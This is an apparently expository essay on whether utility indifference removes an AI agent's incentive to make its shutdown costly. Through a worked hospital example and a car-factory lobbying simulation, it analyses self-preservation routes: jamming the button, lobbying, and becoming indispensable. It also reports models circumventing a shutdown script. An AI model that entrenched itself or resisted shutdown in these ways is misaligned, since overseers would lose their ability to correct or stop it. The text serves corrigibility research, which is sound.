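# Whether utility indifference removes an AI agent's incentive to make its shutdown costly for humans

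## The shutdown button and the person who decides to press it

Utility indifference is a method of designing an artificial agent so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing its own shutdown. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, introduced the idea by imagining a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against humanity. This safeguard can fail because the AI can try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore proposed changing the agent's values so that it would value being destroyed as much as defecting successfully. Later papers replaced the detonator with a shutdown button and treated the method as one approach to corrigibility, the property of an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.

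An agent can discourage people from shutting it down without using force or fraud, by making shutdown more harmful to humans. If a hospital or an electricity grid can no longer run without the agent, the person in charge may see the agent's faults clearly and still decide to leave it on. Whether compensating the agent for shutdown removes its reason to create that dependence depends on what it stands to gain from the dependence.

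### Why an agent would resist shutdown

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for higher-ranked outcomes. For each available action, an agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the largest total. An even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent would trade it for a certain 6. Adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome changes none of the agent's choices, but utility indifference adds a constant to only some outcomes, which can change those choices greatly.

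Words such as "expects" and "prefers" are shorthand here. The argument applies to any agent that acts as though it had beliefs and preferences, whether or not it actually has them.

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Arbital's online reference entry *Utility indifference* gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. Switching it off would mean fewer paperclips, so any action that makes a shutdown less likely to succeed raises the expected number of paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Adding a shutdown routine to the code without changing the goal does not help, because an agent able to rewrite its own code would find that deleting the routine leads to more paperclips.

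The shutdown problem is the task of designing an agent without this tendency. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, divides it into three requirements: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, it does not try to prevent or cause the press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last requirement makes the problem hard, since a machine that does nothing is easy to turn off.

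Philosophers disagree about how much of this applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals and conflict with others, such as respect for what people want, so the argument needs further premises about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the study he treats as the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the figure to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour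 in three leading models by explaining how to comply. No person in Schlatter's study was deciding whether to shut a model down, so the results bear on tampering with a shutdown mechanism and hardly at all on dependence. The argument that follows is therefore about agents that maximise expected utility, and it applies to a real system only to the extent that the system fits that description.

### A model in three steps

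Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action. The overseer is the person or group who decides whether to press the button.

For each first action, the agent has a probability that the button will then be pressed. It plans backwards, working out the best final action with and without a press, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility across both cases.

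The calculation uses two utility functions. The task utility, U_N, covers the agent's normal job and applies if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues describe it as the programmers' first attempt at writing down their own goals, and they include a button because this attempt may contain mistakes. The shutdown utility, U_S, applies after a press. In its simplest form, it takes one value if the agent's final action is a proper shutdown and a lower value otherwise. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to write a good U_S. For example, an agent constructing a building might endanger bystanders by halting its machinery at once, while an orderly dismantling could keep parts of it running for days.

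The designer's job is to combine U_N and U_S into a single utility function, and Soares and colleagues list five things that the combination should achieve:

1. After a press, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no reason to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. If the agent builds other agents, or a successor to itself, it has reason to build only ones that also obey the shutdown command.
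5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

They knew of no combination that achieves all five. The first is easy to achieve, because the agent will shut down after a press as long as proper shutdown scores higher than every alternative. Dependence bears on the second, but whether it counts as "preventing a press" is less clear than it might seem, because the three-step model represents the overseer only as a probability of a press. The model doesn't distinguish between a first action that jams the button and one that gives the overseer an excellent reason to leave it alone if both lower that probability to 0.05.

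### Jamming the button and raising the price of pressing it

An agent can avoid shutdown by interfering with the button or by making the overseer less willing to press it. It interferes with the button when it breaks the link between the overseer's decision and the shutdown, by disabling the shutdown code, blocking the way to the button, cutting the wire, or copying itself to a server that the button does not reach. The overseer then wants to shut the agent down but cannot. In the second case, the button still works, but the agent changes how readily the overseer would shut it down, given what the overseer knows and what humans would lose from the shutdown.

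Most discussions of that second route focus on deceit and pressure. Thornley mentions agents that hide behaviour the overseer would dislike, make misleading arguments against pressing the button, or make promises and threats. Soares and colleagues mention psychological manipulation. All of these influence what the overseer believes or fears. But even a well-informed, unthreatened overseer has to consider what will happen once the agent is off, and the agent can affect that by changing the world. The shutdown cost is what humans lose if the agent stops, such as services that nobody else can now provide. Entrenchment is any change the agent causes that raises this cost, intentionally or not.

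*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a well-known model, comes close to capturing this but leaves out earlier moves by the robot that change the value of "off". In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan so that a human can switch it off first. If the human is rational, she switches the robot off only when the plan is worth less to her than "off". The paper sets the value of "off" at 0, which is harmless in this game because one can always shift a scale so that a given outcome sits at zero. But if the robot could first make "off" better or worse, there would be several values of "off", one for each earlier move, and no single shift could bring them all to zero.

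Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, leave room for that earlier move. In their model the agent acts, the human requests shutdown or does not, and the agent then obeys or disobeys, while a separate function records how well things turn out for the human. They call the human vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she expects to do worse with the agent running than with it shut down. In symbols, where S = 0 stands for shutdown and I for her information, vigilance requires a request whenever

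E[U | I] < E[U with S = 0 | I].

If both outcomes are measured as losses from the same neutral level, the rule is to press the button when the expected harm from letting the agent continue exceeds the harm from shutting it down. Carey and Everitt note that an agent can keep its human vigilant, obey every request, and still avoid shutdown by "making itself indispensable to the human". Once shutdown would do serious damage, the harm from shutting the agent down is so high that a vigilant human has no need to request it.

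Suppose an agent schedules the staff and operating theatres of a hospital, and the hospital's board oversees it. Each year the board investigates the agent, learns the truth about it, and presses the button if the expected harm of keeping it exceeds the shutdown cost, with both measured in cancelled operations. At first, a small office of human schedulers could take over within days, and shutdown would lead to 10 cancelled operations. The agent then reassigns the human schedulers to other work, retires the old software, and moves every record into a format that only it can use. It reports all of this openly. Shutdown would now lead to 60 cancelled operations.

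| What the board finds | Probability | Operations lost if the agent stays on | Decision when shutdown costs 10 | Decision when shutdown costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor fault | 0.70 | 2 | Leave it on | Leave it on |
| Serious fault | 0.25 | 40 | Press | Leave it on |
| Grave fault | 0.05 | 200 | Press | Press |

The probability of a press falls from 0.30 to 0.05. Nobody has lied to the board, the button works, and the agent would shut down at once if the board pressed it. The board decides correctly in every row given its position, but that position has got worse. With the human schedulers still in place, the hospital would expect to lose 4.4 operations a year (0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 10). After the change it expects to lose 14.4, because it now tolerates serious faults that it would once have stopped, and loses more operations when it stops the grave ones.

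The effect depends on an overseer who weighs the harm a shutdown would do. A board with a fixed rule to press the button after any serious fault, whatever the consequences for patients, would press it just as often after the change as before. Carey and Everitt's definition permits this, since a vigilant human may request shutdown more often than she needs to. But few hospitals would want such a board, and the rule is hard to follow when 60 patients are waiting for surgery.

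### What an agent would pay to avoid a press

So far the agent has had no motive to avoid shutdown, and it might have dissolved the scheduling office just for tidiness. Soares and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows where such a motive comes from: an agent that values proper shutdown too little will sacrifice some of its task utility to make humans less likely to press the button.

Write v for the task utility that the agent expects from a first action if no press follows, p for the probability of a press, and c for the utility that the agent gets from shutting down properly. The expected utility of the action is

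(1 − p) × v + p × c.

Now compare a default action with a costly one. The costly action reduces v by an amount χ and raises the probability of no press by an amount δ. Switching from the default to the costly action changes the agent's expected utility by

δ × (v_costly − c) − (1 − p_default) × χ.

The first term is what the agent gains. In an extra share δ of cases it gets to carry on working, and receives v_costly where it would have received c. The second term is the price, which falls on the cases in which the overseer would have left the button alone anyway. The gain outweighs the price whenever

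c < v_costly − (1 − p_default) × χ / δ,

and the right-hand side is the threshold in the theorem.

In the hospital example, suppose the agent's task utility is 100 under the default, in which it does the scheduling and leaves the human office alone. These units are the agent's own and are unrelated to the board's count of cancelled operations. Shutdown is worth 0 to the agent, which is still more than disobeying a press is worth. With a press probability of 0.30, the agent expects 0.70 × 100 = 70 under the default. The takeover described above, called heavy entrenchment here, uses time that the agent could have spent on scheduling, so task utility drops to 95. But the press probability also drops to 0.05, so the agent expects 0.95 × 95 = 90.25. Because this is more than 70, an ordinary maximiser, which receives no compensation for shutdown, chooses heavy entrenchment.

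At a press probability of 0.05, the agent would do better than the default with any task utility above about 73.7, so it would give up roughly a quarter of its job's value to become hard to replace. The value of shutdown would have to reach 95 − (0.70 × 5) / 0.25 = 81 before the default did as well as heavy entrenchment.

Soares and colleagues proved the theorem with cruder behaviour in mind, such as deceiving the programmers or physically blocking the button. But they warn that the form of action it covers is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that reassures its programmers by putting extra effort into making its subsystems obey shutdown commands also fits this form, because its effort lowers the probability of a press. The theorem applies however the probability is lowered, so it covers open and honest entrenchment as well as cutting the button's cable.

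Thornley reaches a similar result without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. His Third Theorem assumes only that the agent's preferences meet some consistency conditions and that the agent is at least a little patient. In his illustration, an agent whose goal is to discover facts gives up 50 discoveries now to prevent a shutdown and make 101 discoveries later, and more patient agents would give up more. His First Theorem applies less well to the hospital. It assumes that the agent's action changes only the chance that the button is pressed, but dismantling the scheduling office also changes the hospital that the agent goes on to run.

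The obvious fix is to make shutdown worth more to the agent, but if the value is too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, as Soares and colleagues show in a companion result, Theorem 2. Suppose the hospital agent could bungle the timetable on purpose, losing 5 in task utility but raising the probability of a press to 0.90. It would prefer this to the default once shutdown was worth more than about 101. For these actions, a safe value therefore lies between 81 and 101. The range narrows if the agent can influence the overseer while sacrificing less task utility, and it moves whenever the agent's prospects improve or decline, so a value that the designers fix in advance will eventually fall outside it.

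Utility indifference replaces the fixed number with a compensation term that depends on the agent's first action, so that the agent always expects as much utility after a press as without one. This changes the calculations that gave 70 and 90.25 for the hospital agent, but not the board's calculations. Shutdown still loses 10 operations in one case and 60 in the other, and the board still presses less often in the second. The question is whether an agent with such compensation would still choose heavy entrenchment over the default, and whether the same is true of every other action that raises the shutdown cost.

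## The view that compensation removes the incentive

On the most favourable reading of utility indifference, the hospital agent would not replace the human schedulers. An ordinary maximiser replaces them because this makes the hospital less likely to press the shutdown button, but an agent with the right compensation gains nothing from a less likely press. Armstrong proved the core of this in 2010 for a chance event such as a coin toss, and Soares and colleagues extended it to a shutdown button in 2015. Neither paper discusses human dependence on the agent, but their results arguably apply to it because the proofs make no assumption about how the agent changes the probability of a press. If they cover an agent that cuts the button's cable, they also cover one that makes the hospital too reliant on it to shut it down.

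### Armstrong's construction

Armstrong wanted a method that would work even if nobody understood what the AI was trying to achieve. This ruled out the obvious way to make an AI indifferent to its own destruction, which is to give destruction the same utility as successful defection. Designers would need to know the utility of defection to do that, and if they knew it, they would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong therefore takes the AI's existing utility function, u, and adjusts it around a single chance event, X, which is either 1 or 0. The designers connect X to the explosives so that it very probably destroys the AI.

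The adjustment works on possible worlds, where a world is a complete course of events from beginning to end. Take all the worlds in which X happens, and put two of them in the same group if their histories are identical up to X. Each group E has two halves: E1, the worlds in which X comes out as 1, and E0, the worlds in which it comes out as 0. Let U(E1) and U(E0) be the average utilities of the two halves, with each world weighted by its probability. The new utility function, v, agrees with u everywhere except in E1, where

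v(world) = u(world) − U(E1) + U(E0).

Averaging v over E1 gives U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0), which is just U(E0), so the two halves of the group are now worth the same. If X comes out as 1 with probability p, the whole group is worth

p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0) = U(E0),

and p has disappeared. This gives the theorem: until X happens, an agent that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the value of p. New information doesn't upset the balance, because two worlds with the same history up to X look identical to the agent until X happens. Any evidence that rules out one of them rules out the other.

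Suppose that defecting is worth 50 to an AI and being destroyed is worth 0. The explosives go off if X is 1, which has probability 0.99. Before X happens, the AI can cut the wire to the explosives, which lowers its utility by 2. An AI that maximises u expects 0.5 if it leaves the wire alone and 48 if it cuts it. An AI that maximises v values each history as if X were 0, so it assigns 50 to leaving the wire alone and 48 to cutting it. It therefore leaves the wire alone, and the explosives still work. Armstrong predicts more generally that if such an AI ever defects, it will most likely do so without seizing the explosives, because the simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

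Cutting the wire in this example leaves the probability of X unchanged and affects only what happens to the AI after X comes out as 1. The rescaling also cancels the AI's gain from cutting it. But this protection ends once X has happened. Within E1 the new utility function differs from the old one only by a constant, so an AI that has just seen X come out as 1 prefers survival as strongly as before, and the explosives have to destroy it before it can act on that preference.

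### From a quantum measurement to an overseer

Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, or possibly a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The probability of a quantum outcome stays constant and above zero, whatever the AI does or finds out. If the AI worked out in advance that X could not come out as 0, the half-group E0 would have probability zero, and its average utility would be zero divided by zero.

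A hospital board is a much harder case because it presses in response to what it finds, which depends partly on what the agent has done. In the hospital example, the agent's actions lower the probability of a press from 0.30 to 0.05. A board that follows a consistent rule is also predictable. An agent that knew about a grave fault, and knew that the board would find it, could be certain of a press. There would then be no worlds without a press from which to calculate the compensation.

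Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event unriggable if its expected probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. A press of the shutdown button is riggable, and so is getting a wristband in their main example, where a robot at the door of a concert decides who gets a band marked "18 and over". The robot later works at the bar, where it gains a point for serving someone with a band and loses one for serving someone without. At the door, it loses a point each time it asks for identification, and a point if it makes a mistake that is caught by a human spot check, which happens 1% of the time.

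The robot expects about 0.50 points per person if it sorts people by how old they look, and 0.99 if it gives everybody a band. It was supposed to use the band to decide whom to serve, but it uses the band to sell more drinks instead. An agent could abuse the shutdown button in the same way, because the designers want it to respond to a press and it can influence whether the button is pressed.

The remedy is to give the robot a corrective reward when it moves from the door to the bar. This reward equals the most the robot could still have earned under the door's reward, minus what it will earn at the bar. It cancels what the robot would have earned from the extra bands, so the robot goes back to giving bands only to people who look old enough. It still serves drinks to anyone with a band. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with such a correction is optimal for the old reward before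 the switch and for the new reward after it.

### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues had already used a correction of this kind for shutdown. In their three-step model, the agent's utility is U_N if nobody presses the button. If the overseer does press it, the utility is U_S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The vertical bar means "given that", so the first part of f(a) is the task utility the agent would expect from action a if the overseer left the button alone. This bonus compensates the agent for everything it loses by shutting down, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The other part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects from the shutdown utility, which removes its reason to cause a press. Because the compensation changes with the agent's prospects, the agent stays indifferent even if it wins the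 lottery, an example from Soares and colleagues.

The agent's first action fixes f(a), so after a press f(a) adds the same amount to every option the agent still has and cannot affect which option is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f(a) depends on what the agent does after a press and the agent's utility function contains f(a). After a press, the agent takes the final action that U_S ranks highest, which is a proper shutdown. This fixes the weakness of the 2010 design, in which the AI still had an incentive to survive after X had turned out unfavourably for it.

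Theorem 4 of the 2015 paper concerns what the agent does before it learns whether the overseer will press. The agent's expected utility from a first action a is an average over the two cases:

E[U; a] = P(no press; a) × E[U | no press; a] + P(press; a) × E[U | press; a].

If there is no press, U is simply U_N, so

E[U | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

If there is a press, U is U_S plus the compensation, so

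E[U | press; a] = E[U_S | press; a] + f(a).

Writing out f(a) in full turns this into

E[U | press; a] = E[U_S | press; a] + E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves

E[U | press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

Both cases are now worth the same amount. Since their probabilities add up to 1, the average is that amount too:

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

The agent ranks its first actions by the task utility it expects if the shutdown button is not pressed. The probability of a press does not affect this ranking, so the agent would not give up any task utility to change it. This holds regardless of what determines that probability.

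The hospital example assumes for now that a press is unrelated to how well the scheduling is going. Otherwise, an action that changed which faults led to a press would also change the average task utility of the cases where the board leaves the agent running, and the agent could exploit that. As before, a proper shutdown is worth 0 under U_S. The bungled timetable and an outright attack on the button are added to help show how general the result is. The attack lowers task utility by 5 and cuts the probability of a press to 0.01.

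| First action | Task utility if no press | Probability of a press | Expected utility without compensation | Compensation term | Expected utility with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the human office alone | 100 | 0.30 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy entrenchment | 95 | 0.05 | 90.25 | 95 | 95 |
| Jam the button | 95 | 0.01 | 94.05 | 95 | 95 |
| Bungle the timetable | 95 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 95 | 95 |

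Without compensation, jamming the button is the best action and heavy entrenchment is a close second. With compensation, the three actions that require the agent to give up utility are each worth 95, and the agent prefers to leave the office alone. It would not give up even a hundredth of a point to become hard to replace, because that would lower its expected utility from 100 to 99.99.

Soares and colleagues also describe the result in terms of belief. Before it learns whether there is a press, the agent acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is convinced that no press will come. Such an agent would have no reason to retrain a whole department as insurance against a press. The compensated agent acts this way even if it knows that the probability of a press is 0.30. Armstrong and O'Rourke compare two people who bet on a coin. One is certain that it will land tails, while the other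 has no such belief but will receive a fixed sum if it lands heads, whatever bets she has made. Both will bet on tails at any odds, because heads makes no difference to how either of them should bet.

Compensation removes the benefit of fewer presses without requiring the designers to recognise which actions are entrenchment. A penalty for entrenchment would require them to define it. Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception and manipulation because the agent would still benefit from the forbidden result and would search for a way to reach it that the definition had missed. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to fight the heating coil. Entrenchment would be especially hard to define, because much of what makes an organisation dependent on a supplier looks like ordinary work, such as a hospital retiring old software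 or moving records into a new format.

### How exact the compensation has to be

The proof assumes that f(a) is exactly right. In practice a small error may be harmless, because entrenchment usually lowers task utility. Suppose that a fraction s of the hospital agent's compensation is missing. An action with task utility v and press probability p is then worth v × (1 − p × s), so leaving the office alone is worth 100 − 30s and heavy entrenchment is worth 95 − 4.75s. In this example, the incentive to entrench returns only when s exceeds about 0.20.

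If heavy entrenchment reduced the agent's task utility by only 1 point, the margin would shrink to about 4%, and the safe range for a fixed shutdown value would narrow in the same way. This matters for dependence, which an agent may well be able to create with little loss of task utility. For example, an agent that is already reorganising the hospital's records might need hardly any extra effort to choose a format that nobody else can read.

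The expectations in f(a) also have to be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that if the agent's model of the world differs from the true one, the designers must calculate the correction from the agent's model. A board that thought the agent's work was worth 70 when the agent expected 100 would undercompensate it by 30%, which is enough to make heavy entrenchment attractive again. The natural solution is to let the agent calculate its own compensation. Armstrong warned that this could be dangerous in an AI that was also rewriting itself, but he suggested that people could check the result using a rough, understandable version of the utility function. They should find that the X = 1 and X = 0 sides are equal for any set of histories they can distinguish.

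Finally, f(a) is defined only if a press and no press are both possible. Carey and Everitt's proof of a safety guarantee for utility indifference explicitly assumes that each instruction has a nonzero probability whatever the agent does. If an agent made a press impossible, E[U_S | press; a] would be undefined. Even a very small probability avoids this, which is why the jammed button in the table still has a 0.01 chance of a press.

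### A car factory that lobbies

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that can use political means to resist correction. The agent runs a car factory that can build petrol or electric cars. The people around it gradually discover the disadvantages of petrol cars and, if the agent does not interfere, press a button at the end of the sixth time step to stop petrol car production. Each petrol car gives the agent a reward of 2 before the button is pressed and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always gives 1.

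At each time step the agent can do nothing, build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later button press. A parameter called lobbying power sets how many time steps each act of lobbying moves the press. Holtman treats it as a summary of how clever the agent is, how many loopholes remain in its rules against lobbying, and how well people and their institutions resist. The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly, so its behaviour reflects its incentives rather than any failure to learn.

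Before the simulation's discount on later rewards, a step of petrol production earns the agent 20 and a step of electric production earns 10. Delaying the button press by one step therefore gains the agent 10, while each act of lobbying loses it one petrol car, worth 2. The uncompensated agent lobbied for a later press at every non-zero lobbying power Holtman tried, from 0.1 to 5.0. At 0.1 it lobbied once, just before the deadline, and gained one extra step. At 1.5 and above it prevented the press for the factory's whole lifetime of 25 steps.

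Holtman first tried to solve this by adjusting a fixed reward. He set lobbying power to 0.6 and varied the reward for each electric car after the press. At 1.5 or less the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 or more for an earlier one. Of the seven values he tried, only 2.0 stopped the lobbying, because ten electric cars after the press then earned as much as ten petrol cars before it. The designers would have to find this value before they switched the agent on, because if people waited until the press to choose it, the agent could lobby them about the choice.

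His correction function, f_c, makes the agent work out the balance at the moment of the press. Let R_N be the reward function that applies before the press and R_S the one that applies after it. Let V(R, x) be the total discounted reward that an agent maximising R would expect to collect from the state of the world x onwards. In the step in which the agent finds that people have just pressed the button, it receives

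f_c(x) = V(R_N, x) − V(R_S, x)

on top of its ordinary reward. V(R_N, x) pays the agent for the petrol cars it would have gone on to build. Subtracting V(R_S, x) stops it from looking forward to the rewards of electric production. These are the same bonus and penalty as in the 2015 compensation term, for an agent that acts over many steps.

With 19 steps left after the press, and again without discounting, continued petrol production would have earned 380 and electric production will earn 190, so the correction adds the difference, 190. Over its lifetime the agent collects 120 before the press, 190 after it and 190 in compensation, for a total of 500. If it lobbies once and delays the press by a step, it collects 138, 180 and 180, for a total of 498. The extra petrol step earns 10 more than an electric step but reduces the compensation by 10, so the agent ends up 2 worse off because of the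 car it gave up to lobby. In the simulation, the agent with f_c built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press and changed to electric cars. It did this at all five lobbying powers tested, from 0.2 to 5.0, and never lobbied in either direction.

The 2015 formula averages over cases with and without a press, but the simulated press is completely predictable, so one of those cases would have no probability. Holtman's version avoids this problem by comparing two agents that start from the same state of the world, one with each reward function. He also proves that, just after a press, the corrected agent's expected total equals that of an agent that keeps maximising R_N. The proof holds in any world that meets certain conditions, chiefly that the agent can keep its reward function intact. His model treats the agent, the weather, and human emotions and institutions alike as processes that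 determine the next state of the world, so the proof covers an agent that wins people over as well as one that disables a switch.

The simulation provides suggestive but indirect evidence about dependence. The factory's lobbying changes only the date of the press. It doesn't make ending petrol production more painful for the people who decide on it, as the hospital agent does with its own shutdown when it disperses the human schedulers. Extending the result to entrenchment relies on the proof, in which the agent's total is the same whatever persuaded people to wait.

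Compensation must also last as long as the agent does. Armstrong expected an AI that improved itself to stay indifferent in most circumstances, but noted that this was not automatic. Armstrong and O'Rourke found that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting its corrective reward. They suggested deducting slightly less than the full value of the new reward, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction. The adjustment must stay small, because Holtman found that a correction at nine-tenths of its proper strength brought back a weak incentive to lobby.

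### The same argument in a causal diagram

Causal influence diagrams offer another way to state the view, and they make it easier to see where dependence fits in. A diagram of this kind represents a decision problem as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are facts about the world. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable X if its expected utility would change when X alone took the value that some other decision, d, would have given it, with every other effect of the agent's actual decision left as it was. In symbols, for every optimal policy,

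E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

The definition requires that the variable be both useful and possible to control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early form of it because an older definition counted everything an agent would like to bring about. Under the older definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even when no move could achieve this.

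Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the agent's utility. In their example, a system recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the opinions, perhaps by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. The designers can remove this path by instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. The system may still change the user's opinions, but it no longer gains utility by doing so.

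The same test can be applied to the hospital agent. Given a choice between leaving the office alone and heavy entrenchment, an ordinary maximiser chooses heavy entrenchment and expects a utility of 90.25. Returning the probability of a press to 0.30, with everything else held fixed, lowers its expected utility to 0.70 × 95 = 66.5, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the press. The compensated agent leaves the office alone and expects 100. Lowering the probability of a press to 0.05 in the same way leaves its expected utility at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 100 = 100. The arrows from its action to the press and from the press to its utility are still there, but the compensation keeps its expected utility the same whatever the probability of a press, so it has no instrumental control incentive on the press.

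Carey and Everitt therefore count the removal of this incentive as an established property of indifference methods. Their diagram of the indifferent agent's problem has no arrow from its first action to the overseer's instruction, as if the agent believed it could only be told to carry on. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an agent's reasons for choosing its policy from whether it would benefit from controlling a variable, but on its account an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if that outcome helps it gain utility. Making a press less likely does not help the compensated hospital agent gain utility, so the agent would not do so intentionally.

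Dependence adds one more variable, the shutdown cost. Arrows lead from the agent's first action to the shutdown cost, then to the board's decision, and then to the agent's utility. If this is the only path by which the shutdown cost can affect the agent's utility, compensation cancels the value of the entire path. If the shutdown cost alone rose from 10 cancelled operations to 60, the board would press less often, but the agent would still expect a utility of 100. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the shutdown cost, just as it has none on the press.

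This is the most the view can claim, and it concerns the agent's incentives, not what happens to the hospital. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores side effects. If the agent's utility does not depend on a variable, every optimal policy may still change that variable in a particular way, even though the agent has no incentive to control it. The compensated agent will not give up utility to raise the shutdown cost from 10 to 60, but it may still raise it as a side effect of an action that increases its utility.

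## The view that dependence survives when it also serves the agent's task

The compensated hospital agent left the human schedulers in place because its only alternative, heavy entrenchment, had a task utility of 95, against 100 for leaving the office alone. Few real reorganisations would increase dependence on the agent without also helping its task. Moving all the hospital's records into one system and giving half the schedulers other work might let the agent fit in more operations, but might also mean that the hospital loses more operations if the agent stops. An agent with perfect compensation would still make that change, because the compensation does not cancel its gain from the better schedule.

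### What the compensation makes equal

The compensation term equalises the values of the two possible outcomes of a single action, but not the values of different actions. The difference of 5 between leaving the office alone and entrenching heavily has to remain, because an agent that valued all its actions equally would have no reason to schedule anything.

Under Theorem 4 of Soares and colleagues, the agent ranks first actions by the task utility they lead to if the button is not pressed, so it favours some kinds of entrenchment. The designers want this ranking if manipulation lowers task utility. But if an entrenching action raises task utility to 104, the agent prefers it to leaving the office alone. The agent even needs this preference to meet the fifth requirement on Soares and colleagues' list, that it otherwise maximise U_N.

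Armstrong's original version has the same limit, because it adjusts utilities only among worlds that share a history up to the chance event. A hospital that kept its schedulers and one that reassigned them already have different histories when the board decides, so the adjustment doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the aim as making a reward depend on an event without motivating the agent to manipulate the event's probability. An agent can meet that standard and still change the probability a great deal while pursuing another goal.

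### How much entrenchment remains

Let e stand for the amount of entrenchment, from 0, where the agent leaves the office alone, to 5, the heavy entrenchment described earlier. Suppose that task utility without a press is

100 + 4e − e²

and that the probability of a press is

0.30 − 0.05e.

These formulas match the earlier figures at both ends of the scale. The term 4e is the improvement in the agent's scheduling as more of the hospital's work runs through it, and e² is the time and disruption of reorganising, which eventually outweigh that improvement. Each unit of e also means that a shutdown cancels 10 more operations. The harm from a serious fault now ranges evenly from 10 to 60 operations instead of always being 40, because the probability of a press can fall steadily only if serious faults vary in size.

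| Entrenchment (e) | Task utility if no press | Shutdown cost (operations) | Probability of a press | Expected utility, ordinary maximiser | Expected utility, compensated agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 0.30 | 70 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 20 | 0.25 | 77.25 | 103 |
| 2 | 104 | 30 | 0.20 | 83.2 | 104 |
| 3 | 103 | 40 | 0.15 | 87.55 | 103 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0.10 | 90 | 100 |
| 4.6 | 97.24 | 56 | 0.07 | 90.43 | 97.24 |
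| 5 | 95 | 60 | 0.05 | 90.25 | 95 |

The ordinary maximiser does best at about 4.6 and the compensated agent at 2. For the ordinary maximiser, a little more entrenchment changes how well it does its job in the cases without a press, and it also makes those cases more common. If p is the probability of a press, its expected utility changes, per unit of e, by

(1 − p) × (4 − 2e) + 0.05 × (100 + 4e − e²).

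At e = 2 the first part is zero but the second is 5.2, so the ordinary maximiser keeps increasing e. It stops at about 4.6, where the damage to its scheduling offsets the value of being left on more often. The compensated agent receives the same utility whether or not it is shut down, so the second part and the weight 1 − p both disappear. That leaves 4 − 2e, which reaches zero at e = 2.

Earlier, the compensated agent left the office alone because it could only choose between the two ends of this curve. When it can also choose a point in between, it entrenches until further entrenchment no longer helps with the scheduling. The probability of a press then falls from 0.30 to 0.20, compared with about 0.07 under the ordinary maximiser. In this example, compensation prevents a little more than half of the fall that the ordinary maximiser would cause.

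That share depends on how useful the dependence is. If the first term were −e instead of 4e, entrenchment would harm the scheduling from the start. An ordinary maximiser would still entrench to about 2.3, while a compensated agent would not entrench at all. If that term were 10e, task utility would peak at e = 5, both agents would choose heavy entrenchment, and compensation would make no difference. The curves are only illustrations, and the answer for a real agent would depend on its job.

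The compensated agent also judges usefulness as though it will never be shut down. In one version of Holtman's car factory simulation, the agent could stop production for a step to improve the assembly line, raising output from 10 petrol cars per step to 20. It did so even in the last step before people pressed the button, although it could foresee the press and never used the improved line. Its compensation covered the cars it would otherwise have gone on to build, so the improvement still raised its total. A hospital agent with the same compensation might install a records system that takes ten years to pay for itself, even if it expected the board to replace it within one.

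### Interference that raises output by 1%

Holtman showed that a little usefulness is enough. In another simulation, the agent could use the third time step to press the stop button itself or to disable it completely. Either action multiplied that step's car production by a factor that Holtman varied between 0.98 and 1.02.

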